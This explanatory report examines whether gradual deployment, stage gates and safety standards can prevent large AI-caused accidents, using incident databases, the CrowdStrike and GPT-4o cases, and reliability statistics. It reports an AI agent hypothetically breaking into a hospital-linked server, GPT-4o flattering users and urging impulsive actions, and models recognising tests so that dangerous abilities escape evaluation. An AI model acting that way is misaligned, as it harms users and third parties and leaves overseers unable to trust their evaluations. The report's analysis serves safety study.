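# Can gradual deployment and safety standards prevent large AI-caused accidents?

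## What counts as a large AI-caused accident?

Gradual deployment and safety standards are long-established ways of making a dangerous technology safer. Gradual deployment, or staged rollout, means releasing a system to more users, places or tasks in steps, with a check before each step. A safety standard is an agreed written requirement, voluntary or legally binding, for how people design, test or run a system. Aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under both for decades. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become safe in much the same way. They expect each sector to test the systems it uses and find faults while few people depend on those systems, and engineers to fix the faults before the next step.

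Others doubt that the pattern carries over. Competing companies have reason to shorten the steps. Between steps, a new model may gain abilities that nobody thought to test for. And some failures may appear only once a system is in use everywhere, without smaller failures first as a warning.

The disagreement is sharpest over general-purpose models, the AI models (such as those behind chatbots) that people can use for many different tasks. Software that reads chest scans has one job, so a tester can list most of the conditions it will meet, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. Listing the conditions is even harder for an agent, a system that takes many actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal that a person has set. Agents are now usually built on general-purpose models.

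From here on, a large AI-caused accident means a single unintended event, caused mainly by an AI system's behaviour, that kills about 50 or more people or does comparable damage. Almost every part of this definition has borderline cases.

### Accident and misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended, whereas misuse is harm that somebody used an AI system to bring about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) divides harms more finely, based on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200 cases. The intentional categories are systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. There are also three mechanisms of unintentional harm, which differ in ways that matter for prevention.

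One kind of harm occurs when the system itself fails. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted home-care hours to disabled people miscalculated the needs of more than 19% of them, and the error surfaced only when a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software. A second kind occurs when human oversight fails. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as possible cheating. Human reviewers should have found that figure absurd, but they still classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results. A third kind, which Hoffmann calls integration harm, occurs when a system works as designed in a setting that does not suit it. For example, search engines that rank popular pages highly have promoted vaccine misinformation. Better software testing might have caught the Arkansas error, but it would have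 done little about reviewers who trusted the software too much.

Intention comes in degrees. Negligence and reckless disregard of harm that anyone could have foreseen fall between unforeseeable mishaps and deliberate attacks, and outsiders rarely know enough about a company's decisions to tell which occurred. As a working rule, Hoffmann treats a case as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

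AI agents make it harder to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. Suppose a company gives an agent a programming task, and the agent breaks into another organisation's server to get a file it needs. The server also runs hospital equipment, and patients die as a result. This would look like a cyberattack from outside, and a person who did it would face prosecution, but no person chose the target or wanted the break-in. If the test is what people intended, the deaths are an accident, however methodically the agent acted. The answer changes if the user had told the agent to get the file by any means, or if the developer had released the agent after seeing earlier versions do the same thing, which would be closer to recklessness.

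California's legislators avoided the difficulty by describing conduct instead of intention in SB 53, their law on the most advanced models. The law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

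### Where to draw the line

The number of deaths that makes an accident large is a matter of convention, and conventions differ considerably. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, included a question about a major harm event in the wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. SB 53 legally defines "catastrophic risk". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, sets a far higher bar for "catastrophic" than SB 53 does.

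| Where the threshold comes from | People | Money | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP survey (Forecasting Research Institute) | at least 50 deaths | $100 billion | any AI-driven event |
| Metaculus | at least 100 deaths | $1 billion, in 2021 dollars | AI malfunction |
| SB 53 (AGORA) | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property | single incident, three kinds of conduct |
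| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | 24 kinds of AI risk |

Each definition in the table has a threshold for human harm and one for financial damage, and meeting either is enough. The ratio of the financial threshold to the human one is $10 million per death for Metaculus, $20 million per casualty for SB 53, and $2 billion for LEAP. Metaculus and LEAP forecasts therefore cover different sets of accidents. A software failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count for Metaculus but fall far short for LEAP, while a train crash with 60 deaths would count for LEAP but not for Metaculus.

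The last column matters more than the numbers. LEAP's question includes deliberate harm, and its respondents named cyberattacks and the weaponisation of AI among the likely causes, along with errors in critical infrastructure, military systems and transport accidents. The Metaculus question is much narrower. It requires the AI system to behave unexpectedly and excludes harm that a person ordered or that came from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Read strictly, these conditions would exclude many of the cases Hoffmann classifies as failed oversight.

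SB 53 is narrower still. The model must have helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed one of the would-be crimes already mentioned, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a general-purpose model recommended a wrong dose across a hospital group and 60 patients died, the toll would pass the threshold, but the case would fall outside the definition because the model had done none of these things. The definition also covers only "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An ordinary crash by a driverless bus would fall outside it even if the bus ran on such a model. A draft in an earlier California Assembly committee analysis set the threshold higher, at more than 100 people.

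### One event or many small harms

A driver-assistance system that caused one fatal crash a week would kill more than 50 people in a year, but no single crash would come near any threshold for a large accident. Harm can also add up without any crashes. Hoffmann describes COMPAS, a program that predicted which defendants would reoffend and wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Over two years it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions, none of which would have made news alone. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, says that harms to privacy, rights and public information are hard to see one at a time but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

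Small, repeated harms may well account for most of the deaths AI causes. With these, somebody can in principle count the cases, trace the fault and withdraw the system, which is how a staged rollout should work. A single large event may happen without any such earlier cases. The dispute over gradual deployment is about those large events, and small harms matter to it mainly as evidence of whether warnings appear and whether anyone acts on them.

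If a faulty update disabled the brakes on thousands of cars in one afternoon, people would die in hundreds of places, but it seems right to call this one event because a single cause acted everywhere at once. If the same fault killed a driver every few weeks for years, the deaths would be an accumulation rather than one event. SB 53 requires a "single incident", but its list of definitions does not include the phrase, so a court might have to decide what qualifies.

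### What the record holds

Most of what the public knows about AI accidents comes from newspapers. The AI Incident Database began in November 2020 and listed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Atherton (2026), an editor there, reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, the last numbered 1618. Annual totals stayed below 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia.

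That is weak evidence of a steep rise in accidents. Journalists pay more attention to AI than they used to, as Atherton concedes to Booth. Editors also add old events in batches, so an entry's date is a poor guide to when the harm occurred; the summer 2026 additions included a cluster of reports from Kosovo. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort the database, tags 51% of incidents as intentionally caused, so about half of the entries are not accidents. Of the 426 incidents it attributes to malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. However, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the language model sometimes invents details and tends to bunch its ratings in a narrow part of the scale.

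A second collection, the OECD's incident monitor, listed about 17,600 entries in September 2026, more than ten times as many as the first. This is largely because it draws automatically on news articles and counts hazards as well as harms. One of its September entries, for example, is a speech in which China's security minister warned about AI.

These collections miss many small harms, because reporters cover only a fraction of them and volunteers submit only some of that coverage. Large accidents are probably over-represented, since Hoffmann notes that the database favors events that grab attention, and an event with 50 deaths does. The collections are more likely to miss AI's role in a large accident than the accident itself. Reporters may describe a derailment or a hospital disaster in detail without learning that an AI system had a part in it. Booth found that even among known AI incidents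 since 2023, more than a third involve an unidentified developer.

Mandatory reporting to governments could close some of that gap. California is due to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents in January 2027. But mandatory reporting may catch fewer incidents than its designers hope. Gomez, Harré and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents officials should treat as serious and tested them on ten real and constructed cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They concluded that common design choices in such criteria systematically cause serious incidents to be missed.

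No event in this record up to December 2026 is an undisputed large AI-caused accident, though one recent event is a serious candidate. Metaculus still listed its question as open in October 2025, so no earlier event had met its criteria. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after automatic flight-control software pushed the planes' noses down, but that software followed fixed rules and few people would call it AI.

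### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts it at 175 or more. Either figure exceeds the LEAP, Metaculus and SB 53 thresholds. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to pick out top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

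Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the choice of this target. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to former officers and others with knowledge of the campaign, the site had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and analysts had missed the new walls and the separate entrance. They said AI might have prevented the strike, since even a web search turned up the school. Six months later, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's own inquiry. These officials cited outdated intelligence and a wrong classification of the site, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled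 systems. Some analysts had apparently noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

These accounts agree that the record was out of date, but disagree about whether AI sped everything up so much that there was no chance to catch the error. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

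Even if the facts were known, people could disagree about whether the Minab strike counts. A system that correctly passes on a wrong entry has not malfunctioned, so the strike would probably not meet Metaculus's conditions. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity. The strike fits LEAP's wording best, but LEAP's experts answered between 19 May and 10 June, about three months after the strike, and their median probability for such an event by 2050 was only 62%. Unless the question covered only later events, most of them cannot have thought that the strike already counted.

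Crootof, a legal scholar, thinks that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if an inquiry confirmed its role, because the fault lies in how the military chooses and checks targets. She compares the case to that of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew deferred to the label despite data that contradicted it. O'Connor describes the same event as human error by an overwhelmed crew, at a time when there was almost no AI. Both descriptions can be true, so whether an accident counts as AI-caused depends heavily on how "caused mainly by" is interpreted.

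As far as anyone has shown, the deaths at Minab were unintended, though the reports of ignored warnings that O'Connor mentions would suggest recklessness. The main cause has not been proven. Minab was a large AI-caused accident if the Pentagon's findings show that the software singled out the school, or moved it up the target list so that people who would otherwise have checked it did not. It was not one if planners using paper files would have attacked the school based on the same outdated entry.

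## How is a gradual rollout meant to stop an accident?

A gradual rollout is meant to reveal a system's faults while few people are using it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, gives the example of a new version of a web service that fails on 20% of requests. If engineers switch everyone to it at once, 20% of all requests fail. If they send it only 5% of the traffic and keep the old version for the rest, 1% of all requests fail, and they still learn that the new version is faulty. They call the trial group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

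A slow release is a precaution only if each step has a stage gate, which is a test or body of evidence required before the next step. The developer must also be able to roll back the system, which means withdrawing it or returning it to an earlier version after someone finds a fault.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) presents gradual introduction as an answer to a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can easily change a technology early on, but by the time they know what it does to society, they depend on it too much to change it easily. Introducing it in small steps lets them learn about its effects while they can still change it. Van de Poel adds that developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory tests, so a rollout begins with steps in which a failure hurts nobody.

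### The steps and their gates

Industries divide a gradual rollout into different stages, but a full one starts with simulation, then moves through closed tests, a silent trial, supervised use and limited unsupervised use before wider release.

In a simulation, engineers run the system against a computer model of its surroundings. Waymo (2020), the driverless-taxi company, replays recorded drives through its software. After a safety driver takes the wheel on a real road, Waymo also simulates what the car would have done otherwise. Simulation can show how a system handles thousands of variations on a known danger, and whether a change has broken something that used to work. At the gate, engineers check that the system handles every scenario on their list, so a danger that nobody listed goes untested.

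Closed tests run the real system in surroundings that the testers control, such as a test track, and can reveal practical faults that a simulation leaves out. The requirements for passing this stage cover breakdowns as well as normal operation. Waymo's, for example, specify how brakes and steering must perform after a component has failed. For a general-purpose model, this stage consists mostly of evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

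A silent trial runs the system on live data without letting its output affect anything. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound scans of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which children would need surgery. On scans held back from the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. On new patients, its AUC was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

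The new patients differed from the old ones in age and in which kidney was obstructed, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original scans to PNG in the new ones. When the team re-saved the new scans as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached about 0.91 on a further set of patients. The doctors treating the children had seen none of the predictions, so the fault could not affect anyone's care.

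In a silent trial, testers check whether live data still resemble the training data, whether the model works for all groups of patients and whether it fits into a working day. Practice is uneven, though. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Silent trials are also less well suited to agents, because an agent's second action depends on the result of its first, which is never carried out in a silent trial.

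In supervised use, the system's output affects real decisions, but a person can overrule it. This step can reveal how people react to the system. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, only a study in which clinicians see the output can show whether it changes what they do or how their patients fare. Passing the gate depends on how often the supervisor had to step in and what would have happened if nobody had. A supervisor who trusts the system too much lets errors through, which undermines both the protection and the evidence, as happened with the reviewers of the English-test recordings.

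In limited unsupervised use, a system runs without a supervisor in a small area or for a small group of users. This can show whether it copes when nobody is there to correct it. By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven themselves for more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were without a human driver. Before allowing this stage, the company reviews all its earlier results for one version of the system, on one type of vehicle, under one set of operating conditions. This is its closest review, because the operator will no longer be there as a backup. Passing it for the wide, dry roads of Phoenix would be little evidence that the system is safe in a city with snow.

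Wider release also happens in steps. It can reveal faults that were too rare to appear earlier and faults that depend on scale. Google notes, for example, that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load. The gate between steps compares the new version's failure rate with the old one's, and engineers have to wait long enough at each step for failures to occur. Even a well-run process fails to prevent many incidents. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users.

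### What a stage of a given size can find

Suppose a system has a fault that causes a failure once in 50,000 uses on average. If each use has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1/50,000, the chances for stages of different sizes are as follows.

| Uses in the stage | Chance that the fault appears | Average number of failures |
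|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | 200 |

A developer who goes straight from a trial of 1,000 uses to a release of 10 million will almost certainly see no failures in the trial and then about 200 after release. Adding a stage of 100,000 uses, and halting the rollout if any failure appears in it, reduces the average total to about 29. Two of these occur in the stage itself. The rest come from the roughly one case in seven in which the stage has no failures and the wider release goes ahead.

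This assumes that somebody recognises each failure. If half of them look like ordinary user error, the chance that the 100,000-use stage reveals the fault drops from 86% to 63%. A stage with no observed failures never proves that a fault is absent, and how much confidence it justifies is a statistical question.

### Five conditions

The drop from 200 failures to 29 depends on five conditions: the fault appears at small scale, failures are independent, the damage from one failure is bounded, the developer can withdraw the system in time, and someone is willing to stop the rollout.

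The calculation used the same failure rate for the trial and for general use. That is wrong if whatever triggers the fault is missing from the trial, for example because the first users are experts or the load is light. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Making a test longer does not help if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

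A trial of 100,000 uses gives 100,000 chances to see a fault only if each use can fail independently. Suppose a system works perfectly except on one day in ten years, when a shared data feed breaks and every copy fails. A two-week trial has about a 0.4% chance of including that day, whether it covers 1,000 uses or 100,000. A correlated failure like this can turn what would have been many small accidents into a single large one.

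A trial is tolerable only if each failure does limited damage, because the trial finds faults by letting them happen. In the 100,000-use stage, the fault occurs twice on average. That may be acceptable if each failure dents a bumper, but if each one kills 60 people, the trial is itself a large accident. Operators can sometimes limit the damage by restricting what one copy can do, with a speed limit, a maximum dose or permission to read files but not change them. In the most extreme case, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out, humanity never recovers from the catastrophe, so nobody can learn from it.

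How quickly a developer has to withdraw a system depends on how quickly people use it. A rollback that takes 24 hours after the first failure prevents nearly all of the other failures if the 10 million uses are spread over a year, but it comes too late if they all happen in one day. Dependence on the system also slows withdrawal, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who did the work by hand cannot switch off the software overnight. There is little evidence on how well organisations handle withdrawal, even in medicine, where *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few direct studies of how they monitor and retire models.

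The last condition is that the person in charge must be willing to stop the rollout. A stage gate is useless if that person approves every stage, and they often work for the company that pays for the delay. Van de Poel's framework for responsible experiments asks for both the ability and the willingness to stop, as well as containment of risks and deliberate scaling up. None of its 16 conditions deals with whether failures are independent, perhaps because he had in mind technologies whose copies do not all run the same software.

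### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers new rules for spotting attacks, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The rules were not AI, and CrowdStrike keeps them separate from the AI models in the same product. The case is relevant because many AI developers also send updates to every copy of their systems.

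CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the program that applied them supplied only 20 values to compare. Nobody noticed because the tests and earlier rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. When one of the July rules gave a specific value to match in that field, the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automated checker had approved the rule because it was built as if the program would supply 21 values.

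CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its software in stages, but not new rules. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new software versions went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released rules faster because they had to keep up with new attacks. For the July rules, it relied on a stress test in March, the automated checker and four earlier updates that had caused no trouble.

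A trial on a few dozen machines would very probably have exposed the fault, since a machine with the new rules crashed the next time Windows sent it a relevant notification. Independence failed most clearly of the conditions, because the same file broke millions of machines in the same way at about the same time. CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes, which was quick by most standards, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

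Staging would not have solved everything. The mismatch had gone through the staged software release in February, and no stage revealed it because no rule yet used the 21st field. The four updates in the spring caused no trouble, but they tested only wildcards in that field.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing its rules in stages too. Each new rule goes first to a canary group and then to wider and wider groups. After each step, the company waits while it collects data from the machines, and it can roll the rule back. Customers can also decide when and where they receive the updates. The drawback is that some customers get protection against a new attack later.

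### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

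The update had passed OpenAI's release checks, which didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its scores on standard evaluations generally looked good, as did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

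That A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the changes in training was an extra reward based on the same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The fault did show at small scale, where a few testers felt uneasy about the model, but the company gave more weight to the quantitative results.

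The steps were also short. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, a day after starting it, and watched how people used the model for the next two days, so most of the monitoring came after the last step. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

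Withdrawal within days was fast enough for a fault whose harm builds up over many conversations, but it would have been too slow for an agent that can delete files or move money. OpenAI did not estimate how many people were harmed. It concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." It said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and would sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers.

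### From GPT-2 to deployment corrections

OpenAI carried out an early staged release with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Unlike the rollouts described so far, this one addressed misuse more than accidents, and each step released a larger model instead of giving more people access to the same one.

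OpenAI later made a broader case for what it calls iterative deployment. It argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger models gives the company and everyone else time to learn from each one, while a powerful system built in secret would arrive with its faults undiscovered. The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument, since real use revealed within days a problem that the tests had missed. But the argument assumes that each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, and that the failures along the way are small.

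Developers now commonly release hosted models in steps, and sometimes they deliberately keep the first step narrow. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. There was less discussion of what a developer should do when a fault appears after release until *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a plan based on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer can restrict who uses a model, how often they use it, what the model can do or what people may use it for, or can shut it down.

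The plan has four parts: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a correction, who has the authority to order it and what customers will use in the meantime. In one scenario, a company reduces the number of requests that most customers can make but exempts emergency services and energy companies it has already approved.

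Smaller corrections matter because developers have strong reasons to avoid a shutdown. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could cause deaths. OpenAI similarly responded to the sycophantic update with a quick change to the model's instructions, then rolled the update back fully.

O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but they note that most efforts to manage these risks are still voluntary.

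### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All these corrections require the developer to control access to the model. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. When a company hosts a model, users send requests to computers the company controls. The weights stay on those computers, so the company can change or remove the model for everyone. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download and copy them and run the model on their own machines.

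The developer can take down the original file and publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the developer often cannot tell who is still running the old one. Users can also retrain the model, which may remove safeguards or introduce faults that the developer never tested for. For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal, calling such restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI likewise could have held back the next version but could not have taken back the ones it had already published.

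Open weights offer some protection against a failure like CrowdStrike's, because each operator decides when to change versions and one bad update does not reach every copy at once. But if a fault is already in the published weights, every copy has it, and repairing it depends on thousands of operators each deciding to act. A developer can reduce this risk by hosting the model for some months first and publishing the weights only if few problems appear. The decision to publish then needs stronger evidence than any earlier step, because any fault the trial missed will stay in circulation.

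## How much testing shows that a disaster is rare?

A trial that ends without a failure is evidence that a system is safe, and how strong the evidence is depends mainly on the length of the trial. Suppose again that each use has the same independent chance *p* of failure. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run would be very unlikely if *p* were large, so it counts against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out every value that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it satisfies

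(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million uses without a failure.

### How many miles would match human drivers?

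*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. By 2020, Waymo's cars had covered less than a tenth of that distance.

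Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and testers then have to estimate its fatality rate from a number of deaths that varies by chance. If a fleet has had *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

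Kalra and Paddock also estimated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a difference only just larger than chance could explain. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time.

In December 2025, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that a hundred cars is an arbitrary number. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be a release rather than a test before release. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, 96 people would die during those 14 years.

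Large accidents are much harder to rule out than ordinary fatal crashes. Suppose a fault in the driving software would cause a crash with 50 deaths once in 10 billion miles. A company that met RAND's easiest target, 275 million miles, would have less than a 3% chance of seeing that crash. Showing with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less often than once in 10 billion miles would take 30 billion miles without one. Yet Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if this software did all of their driving, it would cause about 300 such crashes a year.

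Simulated miles are easier to accumulate than road miles, but they do not fully make up for limited road testing. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a developer with 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Dangers that occur less than once in 100 million miles would mostly be missing from the recordings, so the simulator could not replay them. The developer would believe the car was safe, but with error bars "too big for comfort".

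### Small risks over many uses

The formula for the chance of catching a fault in a trial, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of at least one accident after release. If a system causes a disaster once in 10 million uses on average, a single use is very safe, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% over a million uses, 63% over 10 million, and almost 100% over 100 million. A popular chatbot or a national fleet of cars can reach these numbers of uses quickly.

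A clean trial is therefore weak evidence about a much larger release. After *n* uses without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as 3/*n*, and a system with that rate has a 95% chance of failing within the next *n* uses. A less pessimistic estimate, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before the trial, gives the system about an even chance of getting through another *n* uses and about one chance in 11 of getting through 10*n*. Strigini (2021), a researcher on software reliability, concludes that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a longer period of future operation, and a wide release nearly always involves more use than the trial before it.

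### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Strigini had made this argument long before driverless taxis existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements they called "ultra-high", such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for civil aircraft. They showed that such a strict requirement is reasonable because risk accumulates. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, testing for this level of safety would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

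Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and each later repair removes a rarer one. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

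Better statistics cannot solve this, because testers have too little information. Testers also cannot safely assume that software that works in one situation will work in a similar one. A bridge bends before it breaks, but a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of one unusual combination of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and analysis of the system's structure. They concluded that combining all the evidence raised the level of reliability that anyone could demonstrate, but not nearly enough for complex software.

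Their claim is only about what people can show. A flight-control program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but before it enters service, nobody can tell it apart from one that fails a thousand times as often.

### Counting what engineers already know

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a new car's safety before the test, although no company would put one on the road without good reason to think it safe. Bayesian inference expresses that prior confidence as a probability and updates it with the test results. The usual objection is that the method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. When a test produces few failures or none, these unjustified probabilities can determine the result.

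*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires little prior information. An assessor names an engineering goal, such as a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and states how likely it is that the car already meets it. This prior confidence might come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from checks on a simple backup that can stop the car when the main software fails. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate any real car could have, which is above zero because tyres burst and engines fail.

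Infinitely many probability distributions fit those few statements. The central theorem of the work identifies the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test, and it has only two points. When there have been no deaths, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than the limit the assessor wants to rule out, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. With goal ε, limit *p* and prior confidence θ, the odds that the car is within the limit after *n* clean miles are at least

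θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − *p*)]^*n*.

Suppose we are 90% confident before testing that a fleet meets the safety goal, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the limit is the human fatality rate. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only needs to roughly double the odds. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a fleet that met the goal would have a chance of more than 99%. So 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with RAND's 275 million. The requirement rises to 273 million miles if the prior confidence is 50%, almost the same as RAND's figure, and to 476 million if it is 10%.

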